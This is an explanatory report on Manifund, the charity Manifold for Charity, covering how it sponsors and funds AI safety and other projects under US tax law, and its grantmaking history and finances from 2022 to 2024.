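# Manifund as fiscal sponsor and donor-advised fund for AI safety projects

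## How Manifund passes a donation to a project that is not a charity

Manifund is an online grant platform where donors fund research, start-ups and other projects, many of them on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). It is a small American charity, legally named Manifold for Charity, that began in 2022 around a prediction market. By its own count, Manifund has moved $18 million to 520 projects, including $5.64 million through regrantors, who each get a budget on the site and recommend grants from it. Many of the researchers and young organisations it funds have no charitable status, so donors who paid them directly would get no tax deduction. Manifund is therefore the legal charity that receives the donation and passes it on to the project.

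### Why the donor cannot simply pay the researcher

Americans can usually deduct a gift to a university from their taxable income, but they cannot deduct a payment that covers an independent researcher's rent for six months, however useful the research. The difference depends on section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. An organisation that meets its tests pays no federal income tax, and its donors may deduct what they give. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of H.R. 9721, the “Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act of 2026”* (2026) lists tests that include serving a public rather than a private benefit, keeping earnings away from insiders, avoiding substantial lobbying and staying out of election campaigns. Individuals cannot get the status. A new organisation can wait months or even years for it, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fiscal Sponsorship Is On the Rise* (2023).

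Donors with larger sums often keep their giving money in a donor-advised fund (DAF), an account at a charity, frequently one attached to an investment firm such as Fidelity or Schwab. The donor takes the tax deduction when paying money in and recommends grants later. The charity owns the money and may refuse a recommendation. It seldom does, but Stanford's *Donor Advised Funds (DAFs)* gives as a typical reason for refusal that the proposed recipient is not a qualified 501(c)(3) organisation. So a DAF holder can send $50,000 to a university laboratory with little trouble, but the charity will probably refuse to send the same sum to two people with a research plan.

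A project that is not a charity usually receives tax-deductible donations through a fiscal sponsor, a charity that accepts gifts for the project and answers legally for how the project uses them. People in the field often call the sponsor a pass-through, but the term is misleading because tax authorities object to charities that merely pass money through. The lawyer Gregory Colvin (1993) explains in *Fiscal Sponsorship* that if A gives B money earmarked for C, the law treats it as a gift from A to C, which is not deductible if C is not a charity. However, the Joint Committee on Taxation cites rulings from the 1960s under which a gift may still be deductible when the charity later pays it to someone else, as long as the charity has full control of the funds and discretion over their use.

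A training text of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) quotes a 1989 complaint by John Edie of the Council on Foundations that people thought they could "launder" a gift through any convenient "fiscal agent". Colvin wanted to retire that term because an agent takes orders from a principal, and the charity must be in charge. The donor can lose the deduction, and the charity can also lose its tax exemption. The IRS's *Determination Letter 201712014* (2017) revoked the exemption of a charity that had sponsored numerous projects, often without discretion or control over the funds. *Determination Letter 201922038* (2019) revoked another sponsor's exemption after the agency found too little evidence that it had reviewed payments, made inquiries before granting or followed up with recipients.

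### One grant from gift to report

In 2026, Manifund asked for at least $50,000 from self-funded regrantors, who supply the money as well as the recommendations. A donor who gives $50,000 this way pays it to Manifold for Charity. The donor deducts the gift, and the charity owns the money from the moment it is paid.

Manifund then takes its share, which its *Ways to give* page describes as "a 5% cut of donations", so the charge comes out of the gift. If the full 5% is taken from a $50,000 donation at the start, $2,500 goes to Manifund's running costs and $47,500 remains for projects. A donor who wanted a project to receive the whole $50,000 would have to give about $52,630. For money that the donor leaves to Manifund's general regranting pot, the stated charge is "up to 5%". Manifund could have raised its operating costs separately, but it defends the cut as a way to test whether donors find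 the service worth the price, and says it should stop providing the service if they don't.

The $47,500 is now a balance on the site, which the donor can divide among projects and regrantors. If the donor gives money to a regrantor, the regrantor chooses which projects to fund, and the donor cannot veto those grants. Donors find projects mainly through the open call, Manifund's standing invitation to post public proposals that anyone can fund. A smaller part of the site is for impact certificates, which are shares in a charitable project that pay out if the project later wins a retroactive prize.

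If the donor puts the whole balance behind an independent researcher's proposal, the transaction looks like a purchase on the screen but is legally a recommendation. Manifund's *Grant Agreement*, in the version shown to recipients in July 2026, states that the charity "has not yet decided to give this grant" and that someone has recommended it. The researcher signs first, and the charity then reviews the application and may decline to pay if the project does not fit its mission. The review is fairly light. Staff read the proposal for charitable eligibility and look the recipient up online, and for grants above roughly $10,000 they are also partly reassured by the donor's or regrantor's backing. The light review is part of how Manifund can get money to a recipient within days of a recommendation, as it has advertised.

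The researcher who signs the agreement accepts several conditions. The money may be used only for religious, charitable, scientific, literary, educational or similar purposes listed in the tax code. It may not be used to support or oppose a candidate for office, enrich insiders or encourage people to break the law. The agreement does not mention lobbying by name, but it bars anything inconsistent with section 501(c)(3), which would cover a grant that endangered the charity's status. This matters because Manifund funds AI policy campaigns. The researcher may not change the project substantially without written consent and must return any unspent money at the end. If the charity asks, the researcher must also submit a progress report every six months and a final report when the project closes.

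Under the agreement, the charity pays no more than the stated grant, and only to the extent that it has funds available. Bank and currency charges can reduce the amount the researcher receives. The charity may withhold money or demand it back if the researcher misuses it, gives misleading information or stops work. If the only problem is slow progress, the charity can reclaim at most the unspent balance. The researcher indemnifies the charity against claims arising from the project and pays any tax due on the grant, which may count as income. The agreement also rules out any employment relationship between them.

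### What kind of sponsor Manifund is

Colvin distinguished six lawful models of fiscal sponsorship, and people who use the term usually mean one of two. In his Model A, the sponsor takes the project in-house. The people running it become the sponsor's employees or volunteers, and the sponsor pays the bills, owns the equipment and copyrights, and is liable if something goes wrong. In Model C, the project stays a separate person or organisation and receives a grant. It files its own tax returns, carries its own insurance and keeps what it produces, and the sponsor is mainly responsible for choosing the recipient properly and monitoring how the money is used.

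Manifund's terms are those of Model C. The researcher is not an employee or agent of the charity, is solely responsible for the work, and owns it, subject to a licence that lets the charity publish the results. Manifund tells donors that it handles "all the fiscal sponsorship logistics", which it lists as agreements, transfers and related paperwork. Researchers must arrange their own payroll, accounting, human resources and benefits, which a Model A sponsor would handle for them. For example, the Chronicle of Philanthropy describes a school mental-health group whose staff of more than 80 were employees of its sponsor, the Tides Center, and so got health and other benefits at group rates.

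Northeastern University School of Law (2025) puts typical fees at 10–15% for the full service of Model A and 4–9% for the lighter service of Model C. On a $50,000 gift, that is $5,000 to $7,500 for Model A and $2,000 to $4,500 for Model C. Manifund's fee of $2,500 is near the bottom of the Model C range. Colvin noted that no federal rule sets the fee. He also mentioned a case the IRS lost, in which it treated a 2.5% charge as a sign that a charity was really a commercial business.

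Colvin wanted the sponsor's board to approve a project, and both sides to sign, before anyone asked donors for money, which is why he called the model a preapproved grant. Manifund instead lets the fundraising happen first and makes its decision afterward. Colvin did allow for an arrangement in which the sponsor promises donors nothing and remains free to spend the money on other charitable work, and the "not yet decided" clause fits that version well enough. But the clause then depends heavily on the final review. It would be a poor defence if staff never turned a recommendation down, and the sponsor that lost its exemption in 2019 lost it over missing reviews and records.

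Donors and projects also depend on the sponsor staying solvent. In 2012 the International Humanities Center in Los Angeles ran short of unrestricted money to cover its costs, and nearly 200 small organisations could not get the donations meant for them. The Chronicle of Philanthropy calls such collapses rare, but a balance on Manifund is an asset of Manifold for Charity, and the clause limiting grants to available funds means the recipient bears the risk of a shortfall.

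### When a balance on the site resembles a donor-advised fund

Manifund is a fairly ordinary grantmaking sponsor for the researcher, but for the donor it looks more like a donor-advised fund (DAF). Since 2006, section 4966 of the tax code (United States Code, *Donor Advised Funds*, 2023) has defined a DAF by three features. The fund is separately identified by reference to a donor's contributions, a charity owns and controls it, and the donor or someone the donor appoints has, or reasonably expects to have, a say in how the charity distributes or invests it because of the donor's status as a donor. A personal balance from which its donor recommends grants seems to have all three features, whatever the site calls it.

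The section is most restrictive for individuals, the people Manifund set out to reach. Any payment from a DAF to an individual incurs a 20% tax, which the charity pays. In the example, paying the researcher $47,500 from a DAF would cost the charity $9,500 in tax, nearly four times what it earned from the gift. A manager who knowingly agreed to the payment would owe a further $2,375. The tax applies however well the charity documents and monitors the payment.

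The rules are less strict for companies and other organisations without charitable status. A DAF can make grants to them without being taxed if the purpose is charitable and the charity running the DAF exercises "expenditure responsibility", a duty to supervise the grant. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *IRS and Treasury Release 2025-2026 Guidance Plan*, summarises this duty as inquiries before the grant, then reporting and recordkeeping. Tobechukwu Njideaka (2025), writing for donors at Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors in *DAFs vs. FSPs*, says that no DAF grant can go to an individual or a business. For businesses, that is stricter than the statute, though it may well describe what most DAF providers allow. Manifund's agreement has some similar requirements. It limits what the money can be used for, requires reports and lets Manifund reclaim money, but it does not mention expenditure responsibility.

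A charity can support individuals without incurring the 20% tax in some cases. The tax code exempts a fund that makes grants for travel, study or similar purposes if a committee appointed by the charity advises on the choice of recipients, donors do not control the committee, and the board has approved an objective procedure beforehand. A grant to a researcher picked by a single donor would not qualify. Money in the general regranting pot is less likely to be taxed, since Manifund chooses the regrantors and the donor has no further say. The Treasury Department (2023) and the IRS have proposed rules under which gifts from public charities would not create a DAF either, and a donor would not gain advisory privileges merely by earmarking a gift, when making it, for one of the charity's own funds or programmes. By that reasoning, a gift made directly to a posted project might be treated differently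 from a balance held for months and then spent on the donor's advice, although a grantee's project is not obviously the charity's own programme.

Manifund does not explain in *Ways to give*, in the *Grant Agreement* or in its 2026 invitation to self-funded regrantors which of these routes it relies on, or whether it treats its accounts as DAFs at all. This is not evidence of a breach, since Manifund may classify its funds in a way that satisfies section 4966 without telling donors how.

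A second difficulty arises if the $50,000 starts in a DAF at another provider. Manifund has invited transfers from other DAFs since 2023, on condition that it checks the grants against its charitable mission. The transfer to Manifund is not taxed by itself, because section 4966 exempts payments from a DAF to a public charity or another DAF. The Treasury's proposal, however, would treat a planned series of payments as one. In its example, a donor arranges for "Charity X" to pay an individual the donor has chosen, then recommends a gift to Charity X, and the tax falls on the DAF provider that made the first payment. This closely resembles a donor moving DAF money to Manifund to fund a particular researcher. The proposal would matter less for companies, where Manifund now encourages loans and investments and returns the proceeds to the account. An investment made for income would generally not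 count as a distribution under the proposal, but a zero-interest loan would.

Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship & Proposed DAF Regs?* argues that the proposal would turn many ordinary sponsored projects into DAFs and harm charities more than the abuses it would prevent. The post acknowledges that part of a project's fund can already be a DAF under existing law if the sponsor tracks a donor's share and that donor advises on it, and that this is not uncommon when a sponsor regrants money to others. The Council on Foundations' *Proposed Rule* lists the regulations as not yet final.

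Fiscal sponsorship, by contrast, has no definition in the tax code, though Congress may add one. H.R. 9721 would make charities report every sponsorship arrangement with a non-exempt party, including the amounts, the activities and the names of any organisations involved. It would also put a 20% tax on money that a charity forwards to a specified non-exempt recipient without exercising discretion and control. The House Committee on Ways and Means voted 23 to 15 on July 22, 2026 to send the bill to the full House (*Votes of the Committee*, 2026). If enacted, it would apply to tax years beginning after December 31, 2027. The reporting would probably add little work for Manifund, which already publishes its grants. The tax would give Manifund another reason to document how it reviews a donor's recommendation before sending the money.

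## 2022 and 2023: from a prediction-market charity to a grant platform

The people who ran Manifold Markets founded Manifold for Charity for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Their company's website lets people bet on future events in a play currency called mana, and they wanted a lawful way to make those bets worth something. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an American financial regulator, had shut down earlier markets that used real money, but the founders thought they could stay within the rules if all the winnings went to charity.

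### A charity for people's winnings

In spring 2022, Manifold Markets began paying $1 to charity for every 100 mana a user gave away. Users could choose from more than 30 charities but got no tax deduction, because the company was a for-profit business. The founders also applied to the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the people behind it. They asked for $1 million to $2 million, or $500,000 for a minimal version, and hoped that users would be donating $1 million a year. Two side remarks in the application matter more in hindsight: that traders might owe no tax on their winnings, just as donors owe none on earnings inside a donor-advised fund, and that the founders would like to build impact certificates.

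The founders created the charity to receive a $500,000 grant from the Future Fund. The fund separately invested $1 million in the company after one of the fund's regrantors made the first offer, so the founders had benefited from regranting before they ran a regranting programme themselves.

In 2022, its first year, the charity took in $500,000 and spent $37,239, according to Grantable's *Manifold for Charity Inc*, a summary of its tax returns. FTX collapsed that November in what proved to be a fraud, leaving the charity unsure whether it could spend the remaining $462,761. A bankrupt company's estate can try to recover payments made before the failure, and the staff also found the ethical questions "somewhat thorny". By July 2023 they had spent about $120,000 of the FTX gift, some of it on developing the platform. Manifund said then that it would pay for its new grants from other sources,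 but it did not rule out using the rest of the gift.

The original scheme stayed small. The payment company Stripe once asked Manifold to discontinue it, which upset users, and Manifold later capped it at $10,000 a month. The staff rated it 4 out of 10 at the end of 2023 and had no plans to improve it.

### A trial with forecasting projects

The first new use for the charity came from Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and had run a round of grants through it. He wanted to use impact certificates for the next round but preferred to test them on something small first. Austin Chen, one of Manifold's founders, brought in the programmer Rachel Weinberg, and the two built the first version of the Manifund site in two weeks.

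Astral Codex Ten's *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants* (2023) offered up to $20,000 for forecasting projects. Investors would pay for the projects first, and judges would decide six months later what the results were worth. Only accredited investors (people with more than $1 million in net worth or at least $200,000 in annual income) could take part. Alexander wrote that lawyers had said impact certificates were legal if limited to accredited investors, but that those lawyers probably worked for FTX. The plan was to comply as well as possible and refund up to $20,000 if the government objected.

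Investors spent $33,220 on 18 projects, which the judges and sponsors valued at no more than $31,125. Only three of the projects made money for their investors. In Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results* (2023), Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10, mainly because investors had often backed projects that the final buyers did not want. The largest sum, $8,000, went to subsidising bets on another prediction market. Manifund's staff gave the trial 7 out of 10. They were pleased that the system had worked at all but, like Alexander, thought the projects were weaker than those funded by his ordinary grants.

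By spring 2023, the staff had a site for public proposals and a process for paying the people who posted them. They had built both to run the certificates, but the site and process mattered more to the charity's later role than the certificates did. The staff were also waiting for the forecasting projects to finish.

### Slower funders after FTX

The Future Fund had distributed about $100 million through its regrantors in six months. When it closed, many people it might have funded had to apply elsewhere, and other funders were becoming more cautious.

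Open Philanthropy, a much larger foundation, paused most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and the effective altruism movement in November 2022 while it decided how much to raise its standards now that more projects wanted its money. It kept making some urgent grants and hoped to decide within about a month. Holden Karnofsky announced the end of the pause on January 30 in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023).

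An independent researcher was more likely to apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in small grants to individuals and new organisations. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), by its outgoing chair, describes the delays there. The fund made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023. Its managers mostly worked on it for 3 to 10 hours a week alongside their main jobs. The median response time between January 2022 and April 2023 was 29 days. The mean over the fund's whole life was 54 days, though a few very long waits can raise a mean considerably.

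The chair attributed this partly to FTX's collapse, which brought more applications and made each decision harder, but also blamed part-time staffing and an earlier switch to accepting applications all year round. Applicants could not easily go elsewhere. In September 2023, a manager answering questions for the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) expected Open Philanthropy either to leave most of the fund's grantees waiting for many months or to tell them quickly that it had no time to evaluate them.

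A wait of a month or two is hard on someone without a salary, and it can end a project that has a deadline. Manifund aimed to take less than two weeks from the first conversation with a regrantor.

### Donor D and the regrantors

In May 2023, Manifund was introduced to an anonymous donor it calls "D". D had liked the Future Fund's regranting and wanted to give about $1.5 million through regrantors of D's choosing. The charity, website and payout process were already in place, so Manifund agreed to run the programme and announced it in July.

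D nominated five regrantors with budgets of up to about $400,000 each. Manifund thought five was too few and added 11 of its own with about $50,000 each. A general grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund covered most of the money for these 11. All the regrantors were volunteers, whereas the Future Fund had paid its regrantors. Manifund picked some people with no record of grantmaking because it thought a few would turn out to be very good at it.

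Regrantors could act quickly, even on one of the largest grants. Ethan Perez, who was mentoring junior researchers on language-model alignment, told the regrantor Leopold Aschenbrenner that the projects were short of computing power. Aschenbrenner recommended $200,000 within days, then another $200,000 two months later after seeing progress. The two payments made up about a fifth of the grant money Manifund sent out that year.

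Regrantors often funded people they already knew. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, made nine grants, more than any of the other large regrantors. One was $100,000 for a team led by Jesse Hoogland, whom Hubinger had mentored. Manifund's *What makes a good "regrant"?* later called that grant a success. Adam Gleave gave $10,500 to a former mentee and current collaborator. Tristan Hume, also of Anthropic, directed $150,000 to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Manifund observed that Hume and Hubinger were willing to pay for the talent MATS brought to their company and their field, and did not appear concerned by this.

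Much of the case for regranting is that a mentor knows things about a researcher that a committee would need weeks to find out. But that closeness also makes favouritism harder to rule out. A former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, commenting on the chair's *Reflections*, had become sceptical of moving money mostly within existing social circles with little supervision, especially after FTX. Weinberg and Chen accepted a related criticism, that too many of their first regrantors came from the San Francisco Bay Area.

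Manifund published each grant on its site as a check, with the names of the recipient and the regrantor, the amount and the reasons. The Long-Term Future Fund, by contrast, had stopped requiring public reports because its chair believed that privacy brought in better applications. Some readers of Manifund's announcement worried that employers or strangers could find sensitive details by searching for an applicant's name. Chen admitted to having an unusual view of privacy, and Manifund told people with sensitive projects to apply to other funders.

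The most heated objection concerned two of the smaller budgets. Chen and Weinberg, who had just married, had given themselves $50,000 each. In the comments on Manifund's announcement, an anonymous reader pointed to Weinberg's lack of grantmaking experience and asked whether "corrupt" was too strong a word. Chen replied that they needed to use the site as regrantors to improve it, and that the main donor had known in advance. Weinberg agreed that it looked bad and had been reluctant at first, but pointed to improvements in the site and thought the grants were better than leaving the money in a bank. Other commenters suggested that $10,000 each would have taught them as much. Chen said that amount would pay for a single grant.

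D's large regrantors had a separate pool, so the dispute was mainly about money that Manifund had raised for itself. That money was still charitable, though, and Manifund's staff were the same two people, so a grant that one of them recommended had no obvious independent reviewer on staff.

### The 2023 review

In its annual review, published in January 2024, Manifund reported sending $2.06 million to 88 projects. Of this, $2.012 million went to 54 grants and $45,000 to 34 impact certificates. The categories below overlap, and the averages are calculated by division from the published totals.

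| Category | Projects | Money | Average per project |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Technical AI safety | 27 | $1.57 million | $58,000 |
| Science and technology | 9 | $118,000 | $13,000 |
| AI governance | 10 | $112,000 | $11,000 |
| Biosecurity | 4 | $97,000 | $24,000 |
| Forecasting | 35 | $76,000 | $2,000 |

Users had deposited $2.22 million by then and withdrawn $1.62 million, which left about $600,000 on the site. Much of that was probably money projects had won but not yet collected. The tax figures broadly support the review. Grantable lists revenue of $3.04 million and expenses of $2.63 million for 2023, and its comparison with the following year implies about $1.9 million in grants. The extra revenue may reflect money Manifund raised for its own costs and other programmes.

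In 2023 Manifund was mostly a service for one rich donor, D, whose gift was equal to about two-thirds of the deposits. Its public platform was small. About 40 individual donors gave $95,000 through the open call, less than 5% of the grant money. (The ten biggest individual donors named in the review gave a total of $100,740, so the two figures must count different things.) Manifund had hoped that good grants would persuade other people to give to regrantors' budgets, but few did.

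The staff rated their own work, giving regranting 7 out of 10 overall (7 for the large regrantors and 8 for the small ones) and the open call 6. The only outside assessment of the whole programme came from D, who said in September that the grants were somewhat better than expected and was open to renewing it.

Manifund's staff acknowledged that regrantors knew more than they did, which made the grants hard to judge. They were satisfied because almost every grant met at least one of three conditions: someone with special knowledge had assessed it, it would not otherwise have happened (or not soon enough), or it was an obviously good grant of the kind the Long-Term Future Fund would make. The first condition is very easy to meet when the charity appoints regrantors for their special knowledge. Meeting it is weak evidence that the research was good, and most of the research was only months old.

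The staff also claimed that recipients had a better experience, with faster money and more feedback than at some other funders. They quoted one applicant who called the open discussion "a breath of fresh air". They published no average turnaround time to compare with the Long-Term Future Fund's 29 days, and later in the same review they conceded that they did only slightly better on feedback.

### What the first year cost

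Weinberg, working full time, and Chen, working about half time, ran everything. The open call drew about 150 proposals. Screening them was constant work, many were poor fits, and regrantors usually preferred projects they had found themselves. But the open call did turn up some projects that Manifund would have missed. Chen spent half of a regrantor's budget on open-call projects, including Neuronpedia, a site for studying the insides of AI models, and Holly Elmore's campaign for a moratorium on advanced AI. Elmore's proposal raised the question of how much political advocacy a charity could legally fund. The staff were still working that out in July, and Elmore was collecting money separately on GoFundMe.

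D's regrantors, by contrast, had money but little time to give it away. They were well known and in demand, and $400,000 was too little to justify much of their attention. Until the last weeks of December, much of their money looked likely to go unspent. Then three of them recommended grants totaling more than what remained. The staff doubted that the best opportunities had all appeared just before the budgets expired.

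Manifund had not planned for the rush, and it apologised for refusing two recommendations that it would normally have approved. It refused them only because it had run out of money, so the refusals are weak evidence that the charity controlled its grants.

Manifund's staff also gave projects no further support after paying them. Some regrantors kept in touch with their grantees, and the independent researcher Joseph Bloom sent monthly updates to the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch, but the staff saw little such contact in general. They regretted this mainly because they wanted to help founders as a start-up accelerator does. The lack of follow-up is also a weakness in supervision, and a similar weakness contributed to another sponsor losing its tax exemption in 2019.

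The board had three members: Chen, Barak Gila and Vishal Maini. Gila and Maini had joined when the charity only gave away Manifold users' winnings, and Chen now wanted people with experience in the newer work. Manifund struggled to raise money for that work. Open Philanthropy turned it down, Lightspeed declined to fund its regranting, and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator declined to back its impact certificates. The staff had talked about attracting technology founders and financial traders from outside effective altruism, but admitted that they had not seriously tried.

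### Loans, a tooth-decay company and the first DAF plans

Manifund had also begun to lend charitable money, which most small grantmakers do not do. It made two loans of $300,000 each. One went to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong and was temporarily short of cash. The other went to AltX, a trading firm belonging to Abramovitch, who was also one of Manifund's regrantors.

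According to Manifund, both loans earned "a nice return". It gave no interest rate or repayment date, and Grantable shows only $9,000 of net investment income for 2023, although the charity may have recorded the interest elsewhere or in another year. A single loan of $300,000 equalled almost a third of the charity's total assets at the end of 2023, so a default would have been a serious loss. The loan to Lightcone helped an organisation whose work Manifund wanted to support. The loan to a regrantor's trading firm is harder to defend as charity. Even as an investment, it needed someone independent to approve the terms, and the review describes no such approval.

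The third unusual transaction was much smaller. Lantern Bioworks, a company trying to prevent tooth decay with a genetically modified mouth bacterium, received $40,000 from the budgets of Chen and another regrantor. Because Lantern was a business, Manifund used a SAFE, a contract that gives an investor shares at a later funding round. The charity would share in the gain if the company did well. The staff disclosed that they had tried the bacterium.

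In the review, Manifund planned to expand what it called the "DAF" approach in 2024. It had been using this approach for prediction markets and impact certificates, at roughly $10,000 to $100,000 a year. It now hoped that large donors would keep $1 million to $10 million a year on the site. These donors could put charitable money into prediction markets, private company shares or income-share agreements, in which an investor pays for someone's training and takes part of their later earnings. Manifund might also sell them regranting or evaluations of charities.

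The first trial had admitted only accredited investors. In Alexander's next and larger grants round, which opened in December 2023, anyone could invest in certificates through the DAF model, presumably because investors had already given the money away and could not keep any profits for themselves.

In the review, the staff did not discuss how the plan would fit with the 20% tax on payments from a DAF to an individual. Yet the largest independent donation to any project that year was $25,000 from Dylan Mavrides for Bloom's research. If the law treated that payment as coming from a DAF, the charity would owe $5,000 in tax.

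## 2024 and 2025: paying out other funders' grants

In 2023 Manifund mostly distributed one donor's money. In 2024 it also began handling payments for funders who chose their own grants but wanted someone else to deal with the donors, agreements and bank transfers. The first large funder to use Manifund this way was Scott Alexander, who had tried out impact certificates on the site the year before.

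### Astral Codex Ten's grants

Alexander and a group of evaluators chose the winners of ACX Grants 2024, the grants round run through his blog. Manifund (2024) reported in its first-quarter review that the round totaled $1.35 million for 33 projects, an average of about $41,000 each. Manifund collected the money from donors, paid the winners and hosted the projects on its site.

The staff found the payments fairly simple, since they resembled the regranting of 2023. Collecting the money was harder, because it came from donor-advised funds at several other charities. Problems with Manifund's payment processor also delayed a few grants by four to five weeks, about as long as a typical applicant to the Long-Term Future Fund had waited for a decision.

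Most of the money went to projects unrelated to AI. Alexander mostly wanted to avoid funding AI alignment in this round, and only three grants, worth $131,000, were clearly about AI. Other grants paid for work on artificial kidneys, battery recycling in Nigeria and drones that kill mosquitoes.

A few grants were political. A campaigner lobbying to change the law on kidney donation received $50,000, and an unnamed person received $10,000 to further a political career. Manifold for Charity could not lawfully have paid the second grant if it supported a candidate for office. Alexander told the winners that Manifund would pay them unless their email named them as an exception, so someone else may have paid that grant.

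The charity's 2024 tax return, which the data site Siviq has transcribed, supports Manifund's account. It lists payments that appear to match nine of Alexander's grants, worth about $641,000 in total. Many of the other winners were individuals, whom the return does not list. The return also shows that the grant to Apart Research, which trains AI safety researchers, went to a second fiscal sponsor, Ashgro. A donation could therefore pass from a donor-advised fund to Manifold for Charity, then to Ashgro, then to the project, and each organisation on the way might charge a fee.

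### Certificates that anyone could buy

Applicants Alexander turned down could offer shares in their projects on an impact market. Buyers did not have to be accredited investors this time. Alexander explained only that the buyers' profits would go to charity "for legal reasons".

Suppose someone donates $500 to Manifund and uses it to buy 5% of a project valued at $10,000. If a funder later pays $20,000 for the finished project, the buyer's $1,000 share goes back to their charitable balance, to spend on other projects. Five funders had agreed to consider such payments in 2025, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. They would value a finished project as they would a grant application for a project that was certain to succeed.

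Investors put about $50,000 into 12 projects, which Manifund valued at about $200,000 in total. Interest was so low at first that Manifund recruited 24 volunteers halfway through and gave each of them $500 to invest. Anton Makiievskyi donated this money, and gave one volunteer another $5,000 after reading that volunteer's comments on the projects. The volunteers accounted for about $17,000, or a third of the market, and this part of it amounted to regranting on a very small scale. They mostly enjoyed the experience, rating it 3.8 out of 5 on average, though some found the auctions and valuations extremely confusing and others disliked being asked to seek a profit.

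Manifund had finished two other trials by then. One paid $16,000 to 12 projects that served users of Manifold's prediction markets. The best of them had received no investment beforehand, so the staff thought a simple prize would have worked just as well. The other trial, an essay contest with the newsletter ChinaTalk, attracted no investors.

The staff concluded that they had not yet found a case where certificates led to better funding decisions. This admission is credible because they had spent more than a year building the system and had reason to want it to work. The evidence is weaker for the ACX market than for the two finished trials, because its prizes were still a year away. The market also started at a disadvantage because Alexander had already funded most of the obviously good projects.

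### Sponsorship as a service

Certificates had disappointed, but other organisations wanted to use the payment system behind them. By spring 2024 Manifund was discussing formal fiscal sponsorship with the magazine Asterisk, the campaign group PauseAI and the group Sage. The staff thought they were already sponsoring many projects informally. Manifund was also preparing to host a $45,000 prize contest on understanding an open AI model. It would run the website and handle the money, and someone else would judge the entries. Chen had left Manifold Markets to concentrate on this work, and Manifund had hired Saul Munn full time.

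The largest potential customer was EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund and several others. EA Funds was then part of the charity Effective Ventures and wanted to leave, so it needed another way to pay its grantees. Manifund and EA Funds also discussed a merger. Manifund's notes on the talks are undated but probably come from the first half of 2024, when the quarterly review also mentioned the talks.

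One difficulty was the fee for private grants. Manifund proposed its usual 5% for public grants but suggested 30% for private ones, because its site published everything and staff would have to handle exceptions separately. On a $40,000 grant, the fee would be $2,000 if the grant was public and $12,000 if it was private. About 300 grants had been made by EA Funds in the past year, 32 of them private, so the average fee would have been about 7.5%. EA Funds still thought 30% was very high. It did not much want to make private grants either, but thought there was good reason to when a grant covered something like medical expenses.

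The plan was to begin with one or two public grants of about $30,000, then try a private one, and then handle all of one fund's grants for a month. Manifund offered to advance about $300,000 of its own money when EA Funds was slow to transfer money, though it preferred not to. It also advised EA Funds to look at other sponsors, including Ashgro.

In undated working notes on Manifold Markets' Notion site, the staff considered where they might fall short if they paid out grants for the Long-Term Future Fund. All the money was in "one big pot", and a database table recorded how much belonged to each purpose. Checking the table against the bank balance would not catch a mistake in it if the total was right. The system basically worked, but the staff thought it would need improving if they had to keep several funders' money apart.

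Before approving a grant, the staff considered whether it was charitable and would benefit the public, but they did not write down their answer. After reading legal guidance on overseas grants, they decided that this was not enough and considered leaving a comment on every approved project to explain why it qualified. The guidance cited a case in which the IRS refused charitable status to an organisation that had kept no records of whether the students it helped were eligible. It also warned against letting donors earmark money for someone abroad whom the charity had not yet approved. The staff concluded that foreign recipients would have to keep track of what they spent. The charity sent $416,488 abroad in 2024.

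The notes end by distinguishing between running a new charity and selling a service. The staff were comfortable taking legal responsibility for their own grants and sometimes falling a little short, which they thought normal for a young organisation moving fairly small sums. But they thought a fiscal sponsor should meet a higher standard, because its customers pay it mainly to handle legal compliance. The distinction is sensible but too lenient on the existing charity. Donors were claiming tax deductions for gifts to Manifold for Charity, and the IRS requires even new charities to keep records.

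It is unclear whether EA Funds ever used Manifund for its payments. If the $40,000 average in the notes applies to all of the roughly 300 grants, they totaled about $12 million a year, nearly four times everything the charity granted in 2024. The full arrangement therefore cannot have run for long that year, though the small trials may have taken place. The 2024 return lists a $106,000 payment in the opposite direction, from Manifold for Charity to Effective Ventures for the Long-Term Future Fund.

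### What the tax returns add

Siviq's transcript of the 2024 return includes most of the figures for 2023 as well. Grantable lists no later return.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | $3,035,055 | $4,221,154 |
| Grants paid | $2,492,244 | $3,120,203 |
| Total expenses | $2,628,204 | $3,409,668 |
| Assets at year end | $1,004,000 | $1,838,606 |
| Money held for others at year end | $102,905 | $157,508 |
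| Net assets at year end | $869,612 | $1,681,098 |

Grants grew by a quarter. In 2024, $1.58 million went to American organisations, $1.13 million went to individuals in the United States, and the rest went abroad.

The 2023 grants came to about $2.5 million, well above the $1.9 million implied by Grantable's comparison and the $2.06 million in Manifund's annual review. A large payment that the review did not count among its projects helps explain the difference. Kindora's *Manifold for Charity*, a summary of the charity's grants, lists $827,333 for general support of Manifold Markets, the founders' for-profit company. Kindora dates the payment to 2024, but its dates appear to run a year late. The money came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund through Founders Pledge, another charity. The 2024 return mentions a June 2023 gift of $1,241,000 to support Manifold Markets, and the payment is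 exactly two-thirds of that. The remaining third may be the grant that funded most of Manifund's smaller regrantors.

Chen was working for both the charity and the company at the time. A charity may pay a company to do charitable work, but general support for a company that the charity's head co-founded is much harder to defend as a public benefit. That support needed approval from directors with no stake in the company and a clear limit on how the company could use the money. The charity reported in its 2024 return that it had no conflict-of-interest policy.

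On the same return, Manifold for Charity answered yes to a question about whether it keeps donor-advised funds or any similar accounts. Because the question covers similar accounts, the answer only partly shows whether Manifund treats its accounts as donor-advised funds, and it does not settle how the charity classifies a particular balance. Siviq gives no figures for the number of these accounts or the grants made from them. If all the grants to individuals had come from donor-advised funds, the 20% tax would have been about $225,000. The real exposure is probably far smaller, since Alexander's evaluators and the regrantors chose many of the recipients.

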